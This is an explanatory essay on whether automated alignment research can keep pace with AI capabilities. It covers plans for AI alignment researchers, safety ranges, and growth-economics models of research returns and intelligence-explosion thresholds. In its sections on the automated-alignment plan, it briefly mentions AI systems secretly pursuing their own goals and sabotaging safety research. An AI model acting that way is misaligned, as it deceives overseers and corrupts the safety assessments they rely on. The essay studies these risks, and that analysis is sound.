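# How Much of Alignment Research Must Be Automated to Keep Pace with AI Capabilities

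## What does it mean for alignment research to keep pace?

The companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems do two broad kinds of research on them. *Capabilities research* makes AI systems able to do more, or to do the same with less computation. *Alignment research* aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. The two overlap, since both consist largely of training models, running experiments on them and interpreting the results, and a method that gets a model to follow instructions can count as either. But they can progress at different speeds, and much of the concern about advanced AI is that people will learn how to build a very powerful system before they learn how to make one safe.

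AI systems now do some of this research themselves, which could widen the gap or close it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists open questions about this shift, including whether safety research will keep pace with capabilities research. "Keep pace" has at least four meanings, and how much of alignment research AI would have to do depends heavily on which one is meant.

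### The plan to have AI do alignment research

In 2022 Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, proposed that researchers first aim for something more modest than a complete solution to alignment. They would build a minimum viable product (MVP), an AI system aligned and capable enough to help align more capable systems. Part of the appeal was that skilled alignment researchers were scarce, and such a system would let a laboratory make progress on alignment by using more computing power.

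OpenAI adopted the idea in July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The team had four years to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured to that date. The team planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, run it at great scale, and use it to align stronger systems step by step. It would train the first such researcher on tasks that people find hard to judge, with AI systems helping to evaluate other AI systems, then search the result for bad behaviour and suspicious internal workings. Finally, it would train misaligned models on purpose to test whether its methods caught them. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview,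 summarised the plan as building one trustworthy researcher and using it to solve the rest of the problem. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI had not allocated the promised computing power.

The plan has outlasted the team, and *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, 2026) describes and criticises a current version. AI agents begin with empirical work such as writing code, running experiments and attacking models to expose their faults. One generation of agents works with human researchers to figure out how to align the next generation and to estimate the probability that it is not secretly pursuing its own goals. If the estimate is good enough, the new generation joins the workforce and helps align its successor, and people delegate a larger fraction of the work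 each time. The hope is that every step stays small enough for the current agents to manage.

Automated alignment research is still at an early stage. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten known failures, all measurable with public benchmarks or automated auditing tools, and uses 28 people with technical safety experience as the human comparison. It cautions that its results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

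The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who took up Leike's term in a 2025 series of essays on the alignment problem, gives the best short argument for the plan. An alignment MVP should be no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, so if people could build the superintelligence unaided, they could build the MVP too, and would then have its help with everything else. This seems right, but it only compares the two routes, and Carlsmith grants that both may fail. More relevant to pace, he also grants that a laboratory could build its MVP and still lack the time or computing power to get enough work out of it.

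### The capability frontier and the safety range

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), Carlsmith describes the race using two measures on one rough scale of AI capability. A developer's *capability frontier* is the most powerful systems it has developed or deployed so far. Its *safety range* extends up to the most powerful systems it can develop or deploy safely. The main task is to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety progress, which includes alignment research, extends the range. Risk evaluation helps the developer identify where the range ends, and capability restraint is its ability to stop before that point.

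AI labour can advance both capabilities and safety. In what Carlsmith calls the AI capabilities feedback loop, more capable systems drive further progress in capability. In the AI safety feedback loop, safe access to more capable systems improves people's ability to handle even more capable ones safely. He is most scared of scenarios where the capabilities loop takes off while safety work is still limited by slow, scarce human labour. He thinks people would not have enough time in those scenarios unless the problem needs little labour or developers hold back a great deal.

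In the capabilities loop, AI researchers that succeed produce better capabilities researchers, whereas success in the safety loop mostly allows people to use better researchers that capabilities work has made possible. The safety loop therefore gets much of its growing labour supply from the progress it has to stay ahead of.

Carlsmith acknowledges that this picture leaves out a lot. Capability has many dimensions, safety is a matter of probability rather than a sharp threshold, and a developer that is able to proceed safely may choose not to. Probably the most serious omission is that there are many developers, each with its own frontier and safety range. One company's wide safety range doesn't protect against a careless rival unless the company shares what it knows and the rival uses it. Nobody can observe the safety range directly, either. Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated research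 could produce a compelling but badly wrong safety assessment even when no AI is sabotaging the work, in which case a developer could fall behind while believing it had kept up.

### Four meanings of keeping pace

The weakest meaning is *equal speed-up*, where AI multiplies the rate of progress in alignment and capabilities research by the same factor. It is also the closest to something companies can measure. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies compare how far they have automated safety and capabilities research, using AI evaluations and staff surveys, or controlled trials where they can spare the effort.

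*Equal growth* means the stock of alignment knowledge grows by the same percentage each year as capability. This requires a unit of alignment knowledge, and none exists, so any figure for the stock is an index that somebody chose.

Carlsmith's picture corresponds to a *sufficient level*: whatever the growth rates, alignment knowledge never drops below what current capability requires.

The last meaning is a *deadline*. Researchers must solve all of a fixed set of problems before some date, as in Superalignment's four-year goal.

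An invented example shows how far apart these can be. Suppose capability is at level 100, and a system at any level requires that many units of alignment knowledge. The field has 130 units, a comfortable margin. With human researchers alone, capability grows 20% a year and alignment knowledge grows 10%. AI then triples the pace of both fields, so each calendar year brings three years' worth of progress.

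| Time | Capability (equal to the alignment knowledge it requires) | Alignment knowledge held |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 130 |
| After 1 year | 173 | 173 |
| After 2 years | 299 | 230 |

Although alignment research has received exactly the same speed-up as capabilities research, it has used up its whole margin within about a year, and after two years it has less than four fifths of what it needs.

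AI did not cause the shortfall in this example, since the margin would also have run out at the human pace, after about three years. In the model, an equal speed-up makes the same events happen in less time, so it doesn't change whether a field falls short. Outside the model, it could cause a shortfall in a field that would otherwise have been fine. Chan and colleagues point out that human and institutional responses to new technology may not speed up along with the research, and an institution that needed three years to prepare would now have one.

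If alignment knowledge had also grown 20% a year, the field would have kept its 30% margin indefinitely, but only because this example assumes that the requirement rises in step with capability. If each 1% of extra capability instead required 1.5% more alignment knowledge, the requirement would grow by about 31% a year at the human pace, and a field growing at 20% would exhaust its margin in just under three years. If each 1% required only 0.5% more, the requirement would grow by under 10% a year, and alignment knowledge could grow much more slowly than capability without ever falling short.

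Nobody has measured which of these is closer to the truth. Bowkis and colleagues give a reason to expect the requirement to rise. As systems become more capable, they have more possible misaligned strategies, which adds properties to test for and makes each one harder to detect and prevent. The requirement therefore probably rises, but this does not show that it rises faster than capability, and more capable systems may be easier to instruct in some respects.

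Defining "keeping pace" as solving a list of problems by a deadline is appealing because the field has to meet the deadline only once. If the problems would take ten years at the present pace and the deadline is four years away, alignment research must go 2.5 times as fast on average. But the deadline is usually the date when AI reaches some level of capability, and AI also speeds up capabilities research, which brings that date forward. If capabilities research goes three times as fast, the four years become sixteen months, and alignment research must go 7.5 times as fast to finish in time. This definition also assumes that the list of problems is complete, whereas much of the fear about superintelligence is that it will bring problems no one has listed yet.

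Of the four, the sufficient level bears most directly on whether a given system is safe, and the others matter mainly as evidence about it. It is also the hardest to observe, because we would have to know both how much alignment knowledge exists and how much is enough.

### What the automated share is a share of

The *automated share*, f, is the fraction of a field's research work that AI can do, with each piece of work weighted by the human time it used to take. The remainder, 1 − f, is the human-only share.

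Suppose a research project consists of ten tasks and used to take people 100 hours. AI can now do the eight shortest tasks, which took 40 of those hours. The automated share is 80% by tasks and 40% by hours. If the other 60 hours belong to senior researchers who earn twice as much per hour as the people who did the short tasks, the share is 25% by cost. Measured by results, the share has no clear value, because the project would have produced no finding without both the AI's tasks and the people's.

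Economists often measure automation by counting tasks. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models automation driven by accumulated data and shows that the share of tasks left to human labour can shrink toward zero ever more slowly. In the paper's plotted example, progress tapers off once AI does about 95% of tasks. The model concerns production in general, not research laboratories, but it suggests that going from 95% to 99% may take a long time.

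Spending is easier to observe, and Chan and colleagues include the capital share of AI research spending among their proposed metrics. But this share is a flawed proxy for f. A laboratory that buys more chips for its experiments raises its capital share whether or not any AI does research on them, and if AI labour becomes very cheap, it can take over much of the work while accounting for little of the budget.

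Measuring f in hours has a different weakness. The definition uses the time work used to take, because otherwise a task that AI now finishes in a minute would count for almost nothing. But those past hours don't include work that automation creates. Chan and colleagues expect that automation could shift people toward verifying that experiments were sound, and much of that checking did not exist before AI did the experiments. So f can be high even when the staff are as busy as before.

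So AI can write 80% of the code without automating 80% of the research. Chan and colleagues divide AI research into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments (which includes most of the coding), running them, and analysing the results. Suppose that coding takes 30 of every 100 hours of research and AI writes 80% of the code. The automated share is then 24%, assuming the AI's lines would have taken as long to write as the rest. If AI writes the routine lines, and those used to take only half of the coding time, the share is 15%. Company figures, such as Alphabet's that AI generates half of new code at Google, are therefore little help in estimating f without a breakdown of how researchers spend their time.

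Alignment research adds a complication that no choice of weights fully removes. In the early stages of automation that Bowkis and colleagues outline, people still make the judgements that the rest of the research depends on, such as whether a test result is evidence of how a system will behave outside the test. A judgement like that might take an afternoon and invalidate a year of experiments, yet it would count for very little if work were weighted by hours.

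### Four terms from economics

Models that connect the automated share to the speed of research come from the economics of growth, and they rely on a small vocabulary.

A *production function* gives the amount of output for any combination of inputs. A bakery with two bakers and one oven might make 200 loaves a day, and 260 with a second oven. For research, the inputs are human researchers, AI labour and computing power, and the output is new knowledge.

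An *elasticity* is the percentage by which one thing changes when another changes by 1%. If a café raises its prices by 10% and sells 5% fewer coffees, the elasticity of its sales with respect to price is −0.5. The figures of 1.5 and 0.5 in the case above are also elasticities. Each is the percentage by which alignment knowledge must grow when capability grows by 1%, which we can call the *safety requirement elasticity*, written θ.

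*Diminishing returns* set in when each further unit of input adds less than the one before. In research, this happens because the easy discoveries are made first, leaving harder ones for later. A separate problem is that people working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that automation can offset diminishing returns to ideas, partly because progress in one research sector helps others and partly because higher output funds more research.

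The *elasticity of substitution* (σ) describes how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. Formally, it is the percentage change in the ratio in which a producer uses two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%, with output held constant. Left and right shoes have a σ of 0, since no number of left shoes makes up for a missing right one. Butter and margarine have a high σ, since most cooks can easily replace one with the other. In the standard models, a fixed amount of one input caps output, however plentiful the other becomes, only if σ is below 1. If AI can run any number of alignment experiments but only people can judge which ones are meaningful, a σ below 1 implies that the supply of human judgement eventually limits the whole field.

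## How do growth models describe research that gets harder?

In the example above, capability grew 20% a year until AI permanently tripled that rate. Growth economics offers an account of what determines such rates and whether they can last. Most of that account is based on an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe the productivity of a whole economy. Researchers have since applied it to single technologies such as computer chips, and recently to AI.

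### The Jones equation

In the notation used here, the equation is

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology reached so far, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. In models of AI, A usually stands for algorithmic efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the inverse of the training computation needed to reach a given capability, so A doubles if a new method reaches the same capability with half the computation. R is research input, the combined effective effort of everyone and everything doing the research. The constant δ converts units of effort into units of progress.

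The duplication parameter, λ, measures how much progress researchers lose by duplicating each other's efforts. If λ is 1, they lose nothing, and doubling the research input doubles progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the input multiplies progress by only about 1.4.

Idea difficulty, β, is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns progress into a percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ · R^λ · A^(−β)

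If research input is fixed and β is 1, every doubling of A halves the growth rate. If β is 0.2, a doubling cuts the growth rate by 13%, and if β is 3, by almost 90%.

If β were 0, past discoveries would not slow growth. Paul Romer's influential 1990 model has this form, with λ equal to 1, so a fixed number of researchers produces steady growth indefinitely, and doubling their number doubles the growth rate. The US record doesn't fit this model. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimates that US research input grew by 5.15% a year between 1948 and 2014, a more than 25-fold increase in total. Total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, grew by an average of 1.41% a year over the same period, and its growth rate did not rise anywhere near 25-fold.

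With β above 0, growth stays constant only if R^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β. A quantity that grows at a certain rate grows about λ times as fast when raised to the power λ, so the condition is

λ × growth of R = β × growth of A

and therefore

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of R

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. If r is 0.32, keeping technology growing at 2% a year takes 6.25% more research input every year, so the research workforce must double about every eleven years. Over time, the growth rate of A tends toward r times the growth rate of R. When A grows faster than that, ideas get harder to find faster than research input grows, and A's growth slows. If research input stops growing, A still rises, but its percentage growth falls toward zero.

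Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, integrates the equation and finds that A^β grows in proportion to the sum of R^λ over time. Once A is far above its starting level, doubling the research input at every past moment would therefore have multiplied A by 2^r, so r can also be read as the number of extra times A would have doubled.

A one-off tripling of research input could not have produced the tripled pace in the example. With λ equal to 1, it would triple the growth rate at first, but as A rose, growth would eventually return to its old rate. The lasting effect would be a higher level of A, and its size depends on the field's r. A would end up about 3.7 times as high as it would have been without the boost if r is 1.2, and 1.7 times as high if r is 0.5. To keep growing at three times the old rate, a field needs research input that grows three times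 as fast as before.

### How economists estimate idea difficulty

The usual method is to compare how fast research input grew with how fast the technology improved. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. An 18-fold increase is a little over four doublings. Chip density doubled about 21 times between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s, assuming one doubling every two years. If λ is 1, β is therefore about 0.2 and r about 5. Each doubling of density needed only about 15% more researchers than the one before.

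Bloom and colleagues' central estimate of β for the whole US economy is about 3.1, again with λ set to 1, which makes r about 0.32. At that β, keeping the same growth rate would take more than eight times as many researchers after productivity doubles.

Part of the gap between 0.2 and 3.1 comes from the choice of unit. Suppose engineers recorded the square of chip density instead of density itself. Every doubling of density would count as two doublings, so β would halve to 0.1 and r would double to 10 without any change in the chips. The value of r is therefore definite only once we specify what A measures. For alignment research, r would depend on the chosen index of knowledge.

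Estimating λ and β separately is also statistically difficult, because research input and productivity have both risen fairly smoothly since 1948, with a correlation of 0.974 in the data that Bloom and colleagues used. The ratio of λ and β is easy to estimate. Erdil and colleagues calculate that the 67 years of data carry about as much information for separating the two as three independent observations would.

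They also tested whether λ could be zero, that is, whether research input has no effect on productivity, and could not rule it out (p = 0.13). This means that they may have counted the wrong researchers, and that most of the support for the economy-wide figure comes from what economists already assumed about research. It doesn't show that research is useless, which would be very hard to believe.

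### What changes when AI does the research

So far research input has come from outside the equation. Companies hire more people, and how many they hire has nothing to do with A. If AI does all the research, that stops being true, because better AI adds to the workforce. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes the standard way to model this. AI labour, X, equals the computing power devoted to research, C, multiplied by efficiency, A. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Putting X = C · A in place of R gives

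dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

and, after dividing by A,

growth rate of A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

With computing power fixed, the sign of the exponent λ − β determines whether growth speeds up or slows down. Each improvement enlarges the workforce, which raises growth through λ, but also makes further ideas harder to find, which lowers growth through β. Growth speeds up if λ exceeds β, or equivalently if r exceeds 1. It is steady if r equals 1 and slows if r is below 1.

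By this rule, a machine able to design better machines may not set off an intelligence explosion if returns diminish quickly enough, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that such a machine would "unquestionably" do so. A fully automated laboratory with an r of 0.8 could be much faster than a human one on its first day and still slow down every day after.

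If λ is 1, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1−β). In the table, the first doubling is assumed to take a year.

| Returns to research (r) | Idea difficulty (β) | Change in growth rate per doubling of A | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.83 | up about 12% | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 1 | none | 10 years |
| 0.83 | 1.20 | down about 13% | 20.6 years |

Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about a thousand, and a modest drop in r, from 1.2 to 0.83, makes them take more than three times as long. Progress continues even at 0.83, so an automated field that is slowing down could still make a great deal of progress.

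The value of r determines whether growth speeds up or slows down, but how quickly it does so depends on the gap between λ and β. If λ were 0.39 and β were 0.48, r would still be a little over 0.8, but each doubling of A would lower the growth rate by only about 6%.

World population once behaved like the accelerating case, as more people produced more food and more ideas for producing food, which supported still more people. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), which the research organisation Forethought describes as a rough note, gives successive population doubling times after the year 0 of about 1,100, 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Forethought expects r in any such process eventually to fall below 1 as the process nears physical limits, so that acceleration always gives way to slowing growth.

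The equation by itself has no such limit. At an r of 1.2 each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last, so infinitely many of them would fit into a little over nine years. Ord doubts that anyone working in the field believes this literally, and treats the infinity as a sign that something the model leaves out must take over first. His own candidate is the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the loop from one AI system to its improved successor. Growth can reach infinity in finite time only if generations shrink rapidly toward zero length. If each needs at least, say, a week of training, growth may for a while be faster than exponential but cannot have a vertical asymptote. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent 1 + λ − β. Its critical value is also 1, which makes it easy to confuse with λ/β.)

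Assuming that AI labour rises in proportion to A is another simplification. If a 1% gain in A instead raises AI labour by η%, acceleration requires λη to exceed β in Tadepalli's version of the rule. Most studies measure training efficiency, for which η need not be 1, because the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much compute a model uses after training. A technique that halves the compute needed to train a model may not reduce the compute needed to run it.

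The rule also assumes that AI does all the work and that experiments never run short of computing power. If people still do part of the work, AI labour is only part of R, and its growth feeds back more weakly. Trammell and Korinek (2023) find a similar ambiguity for the whole economy in their literature review, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. According to their review, automating production would reliably raise growth, but the effect of automating research alone is less certain. It might accelerate growth if the work can be spread across many machines in parallel (a high λ in Jones's terms), but otherwise growth might remain bounded.

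### How large are the returns to software research?

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test proposed changes on a shared network. Erdil and colleagues had 255 observations of its efficiency between 2013 and 2024. They inferred efficiency from playing strength, using a formula that converts gains in strength into equivalent increases in computing power, and measured research input by the number of tests completed per day. Because tests and efficiency did not rise in lockstep, they could estimate both λ (0.39) and β (0.48), so r is about 0.83.

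Dividing the growth rates would have given an r of 2.4, since efficiency grew 55% a year and testing 23%. Division works when a field is in its steady state, and Stockfish apparently was not. With an r of 0.83, testing that grows 23% a year can sustain only about 19% annual efficiency growth, so on the fitted model much of the observed growth was temporary. A large part of it came in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions.

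Erdil and colleagues had only one long-run rate of improvement for each of four other kinds of software. They started with deliberately vague assumptions about the parameters and updated them on that rate, using the number of people who published papers on the subject as the input. Forethought reports two more estimates for AI software, one by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden and one by Daniel Eth and Davidson. Tadepalli gives a newer estimate.

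| Source | What improves | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess program | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
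| Erdil and colleagues | Programs that solve logic problems | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software, including new capabilities | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software, after allowing for limited computing power | none given | 0.5–2 |
| Tadepalli | AI efficiency on a fixed set of tasks | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Only the estimate for logic problems has a range entirely above 1, and no range lies entirely below it. Even the chess estimate, the most precise, is not statistically distinguishable from 1.

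Some of the spread probably reflects real differences between fields, but much of it comes from what each study counts as progress. Most count only efficiency gains. Davidson and Houlden raise their estimate to include new capabilities, then lower it for other reasons, such as limited computing power for experiments. Efficiency is also hard to measure, because a new method may save a lot of computation on large models and almost none on small ones. According to Tadepalli, estimates of how fast AI efficiency improves differ by a factor of about ten. When a study calculates r by dividing growth rates, any error in the efficiency growth rate makes r wrong by the same proportion.

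The choice of research input matters just as much. The chess estimate uses computer tests as its input, so its 0.83 measures the return to more testing. It is weak evidence about the return to adding people, or AI systems that do people's work. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues counted only authors whose papers also dealt with deep learning. In a young field, a group this narrow often grows much faster than the wider community because it starts from almost nothing, and faster growth in the input lowers the estimate of r. They found no principled way to choose between narrow and broad counts with so little data.

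For estimating what AI labour could do, the most worrying omission is the computing power that researchers use for experiments. It grew alongside the number of researchers, so counting only researchers attributes to them some progress that came from computing power. Suppose efficiency doubles ten times while the number of researchers doubles eight times and experimental computing power doubles twelve times. Counting only researchers gives an r of 1.25, which implies acceleration. But if researchers and computing power matter equally, so that research input is the square root of their product, then research input doubled ten times and r is 1. If computing power now stays fixed, doubling the researchers adds only half a doubling to research input and to efficiency, so the value to use in the rule is 0.5 rather than 1.25.

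These numbers are invented, and nobody has established how much experimental computing power matters relative to labour. Still, any study that leaves out a growing input overstates the effect of the inputs it counts, so the estimates based on counting authors look too high as measures of what labour alone can do.

Forethought puts the chance that fully automated software research would accelerate at about 50%, leaving aside any human decision to slow it. Tadepalli's simulations show acceleration in 49% of runs, in a model that also requires AI to keep taking over new research tasks. Both draw on overlapping estimates of past progress, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. In Tadepalli's simulations, acceleration occurs in none of the runs with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Measuring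 that rate better would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than better measurements of all the other inputs combined.

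## At what automated share does AI research begin to speed itself up?

When AI does all the research on AI software and computing power stays fixed, progress accelerates if the returns to research, r, exceed 1. The simplest way to extend this rule to partial automation is to treat research input as a weighted product of AI labour and human labour:

R = X^f · L^(1−f)

L is the number of human researchers. A 1% rise in AI labour now raises research input by only f%, so progress accelerates if f · r exceeds 1. If r is 1.2, AI has to do more than 83% of the research. If r is 0.83, as in the chess estimate, no share is enough.

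Davidson and colleagues nevertheless find that growth can become explosive when AI does only 13% of the work. Their figure is much lower because their model includes more feedback loops. AI also helps design chips and produce ordinary goods, and the economy spends part of the extra output on more chips, which run more AI.

### Four loops through AI labour

The model has four sectors. Software research makes AI more efficient, chip research makes computing power cheaper, general research raises productivity in the rest of the economy, and the goods sector produces the output that pays for everything, including chips. Growth becomes explosive if

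f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1 − α)β_A) > 1

The subscripts stand for goods (Y), software (S), chip hardware (H) and general research (A), and α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital. Each term is the strength of one loop, measured as the percentage by which AI labour eventually rises through that loop after an initial 1% rise.

In the software loop, 1% more AI labour raises research input by f_S%. This eventually raises software efficiency by f_S/β_S%, so the same chips can run that much more AI labour. The chip term works the same way, except that the gain is more computing power per dollar.

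In the goods loop, AI labour that does a fraction f_Y of workers' tasks raises output, and if a constant fraction of output is spent on chips, the number of chips rises in proportion. At first output rises by less than f_Y%, because labour contributes only 1 − α of production. But some of the extra output goes into buildings and machines, which raise output further, and once this capital has caught up, the total gain is f_Y%. General research also raises output and gets the same boost from added capital, which is why 1 − α appears in its denominator.

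If the terms add up to 0.8, a 1% rise in AI labour leads to a further rise of 0.8%, then 0.64%, and so on towards zero. If they add up to 1.1, each rise is larger than the one before.

The thresholds follow from the estimates of β. Bloom and colleagues estimate β at about 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for the whole economy, and about 1 is a reasonable central value for AI software. If AI did all the work in a sector, the strength of the loop would therefore be 1 for goods, 1 for software, 5 for chips and about 0.5 for general research.

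| Where AI does a share f of the work | Combined loop strength | Threshold for f |
|---|---|---|
| Every sector | 7.5 × f | 13% |
| Software and chip research | 6 × f | 17% |
| Chip research only | 5 × f | 20% |
| Software research only | 1 × f | 100% |

The capital share hardly matters because it affects only the weakest term. Any labour share between a half and two thirds gives a threshold of 13% in the first row.

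Chip research supplies two thirds of the combined strength in that row. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, that automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in goods production. But the condition gives a ratio of five. A ratio of ten would need a β of 0.1, which would lower the threshold for chip research alone to 10%.

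The β of 0.2 also comes from the history of chip density, but the loop depends on how much AI a dollar of chips can run. If progress on that measure has a β of 0.4, the threshold for chip research alone doubles to 40%, and the threshold for every sector rises to 20%. So the 13% is largely an estimate about chips, and we can infer little from it about how much of AI software research has to be automated.

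Only the last row of the table matches the definition of self-sustaining acceleration used here, which holds human staff and computing hardware fixed. In that row, the threshold is 1/r, or about 100%, so even a fully automated software field would be near the border between slowing and accelerating growth. Forethought ranks the loops in a similar order. It estimates the chance of sustained acceleration at 50% from software, about 65% from better chip technology alone, and about 80% from producing more chips alone.

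### What the low thresholds assume

The weighted product at the start of this section is a Cobb–Douglas function, which has an elasticity of substitution of 1. Under this function, adding AI labour can raise research input without limit, even if human labour stays fixed. With an automated share of 13%, a millionfold increase in AI labour raises research input about sixfold when human labour on the other 87% of tasks doesn't change.

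If research instead needed every task in fixed proportions, the gain from moving people off the automated tasks and onto the rest could never exceed about 15%, and the 13% threshold would disappear. Davidson and colleagues say their assumption rules out such bottlenecks, which they believe matter in reality. They also show that automating new tasks fast enough can offset the bottlenecks, in which case how fast f rises matters as well as its level.

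Under Cobb–Douglas, a task's weight in f is its share of spending, because a company that minimises its costs spends a fixed fraction of its budget on each task. A chip company that has automated the cheapest 20% of its research hours is therefore still below the 20% threshold.

### Growth below and above the threshold

Automation raises growth before it makes growth explosive. In the model, human research and population growth already drive economic growth, and the feedback loops multiply their effect. If a 1% rise leads to a further rise of L%, then L²%, and so on, the total effect is about 1/(1 − L) times the original. Growth is therefore roughly twice as fast as it would be without the loops when L is 0.5, four times as fast at 0.75 and ten times as fast at 0.9, and it becomes explosive when L reaches 1.

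With the numbers in the table, half strength corresponds to about 7% automation in every sector. Davidson and colleagues report that the long-run growth rate doubles at 8%. Only 5 percentage points later, at 13%, growth no longer has a limit. Small errors in f therefore matter near the threshold. It would be hard to tell 10% automation from 12% in practice, but by the rough rule, 10% gives about four times the original growth rate and 12% gives about ten times.

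Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation of an economy well past the threshold, calibrated to trends in AI progress. AI does all software research and 5% of the work in every other sector, and the simulated economy reaches a singularity, where the equations give infinite output, within six years. So little automation is enough in the other sectors because software alone contributes 1.0 to the total in the table. Chip research adds 0.25, and goods and general research add about 0.08 between them, for a total of 1.33.

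The simulation illustrates the mechanism but is a poor forecast. It leaves out the bottlenecks and assumes full automation of software research, which is the hard part. It also relies on returns to software research (r) being close to 1. If r were 0.6, the same automation would give a total of about 0.93, and there would be no singularity.

### A threshold measured in research productivity

Nobody outside the companies can observe f directly, so Cunningham and colleagues propose measuring how much a better AI model helps research, and deriving a threshold for that effect instead.

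In their basic model the loop has three links. Research effort makes algorithms more efficient, efficient algorithms make models more capable, and capable models add to research effort. Each link has an elasticity, and the strength of the loop is the product of the three. Suppose each 1% of efficiency raises capability by 2%, each 1% of capability raises research effort by 0.4%, and each 1% of research effort eventually raises efficiency by 1%. The product is 0.8, so a 1% improvement leads to a further 0.8% improvement after one pass through the loop, and progress slows unless people or computing power are added. Because the elasticities multiply, one very weak link is enough to stop the loop.

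When several loops run in parallel, their strengths add, much as they do in the four-sector model. The software term in that model, f_S/β_S, is the returns to research multiplied by the share of research that responds to AI labour.

Cunningham and colleagues could estimate two of the links. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, as have the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks. Across models, the score rises by about 6.5 points when training computation grows 2.7-fold, or about 15 points when it grows tenfold. They assume that a 2.7-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the score as much as a 2.7-fold increase in computation.

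They found almost no evidence about the remaining quantity, the effect of capability on research effort, so they calculated how large it would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. With a return to research of 1, a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency must also make research effort 2.7 times as large. That increase is spread over 6.5 ECI points, and 1/6.5 is about 0.15, so each point must raise research productivity by about 15% in logarithmic terms, or about 17% as an ordinary percentage. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores one point more than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by that much.

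They estimated the actual gain since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its first coding agent. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They treated the initial gain as zero because studies at the time did not clearly show any benefit from AI. Anthropic's engineers later reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points averages about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required an almost twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

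### How firm are the 15% and the 9%?

The 15% threshold depends heavily on the assumed speed of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates from 1.5-fold a year for small-scale training to tenfold a year for all the methods that go into a model. If research effort still triples every year, the threshold becomes about 42% per point with the lowest estimate and 7% with the highest. If algorithmic progress is faster than roughly sevenfold a year, even their own figure of 9% would imply self-sustaining acceleration.

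Two other considerations would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If this has made research effort grow faster than threefold a year recently, and efficiency has not grown that fast, the return to research is below 1. There is also evidence that many algorithmic advances help mostly at large scale. If so, better algorithms would add fewer than 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold gain when training hardware is fixed.

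The 9% figure, by contrast, is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. It also measures only engineers' output, which is one input to research among several. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour has a weight of one third and experimental computing power does not grow, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per ECI point. A survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI abilities, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Those gains would give 2% to 4% per ECI point before allowing for other inputs.

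The comparison also mixes models, because the gain comes from the engineers' answers in the report on Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are the distance to Opus 4.8.

Still, 3% is below even the lowest of these thresholds, so the loop has probably not been self-sustaining, on average, since coding agents appeared. We can infer much less about the latest models from this average. If all the fourfold gain had come in the last nine points, the rate over those points would have been 15%. Cunningham and colleagues expect that the gain per point is rising.

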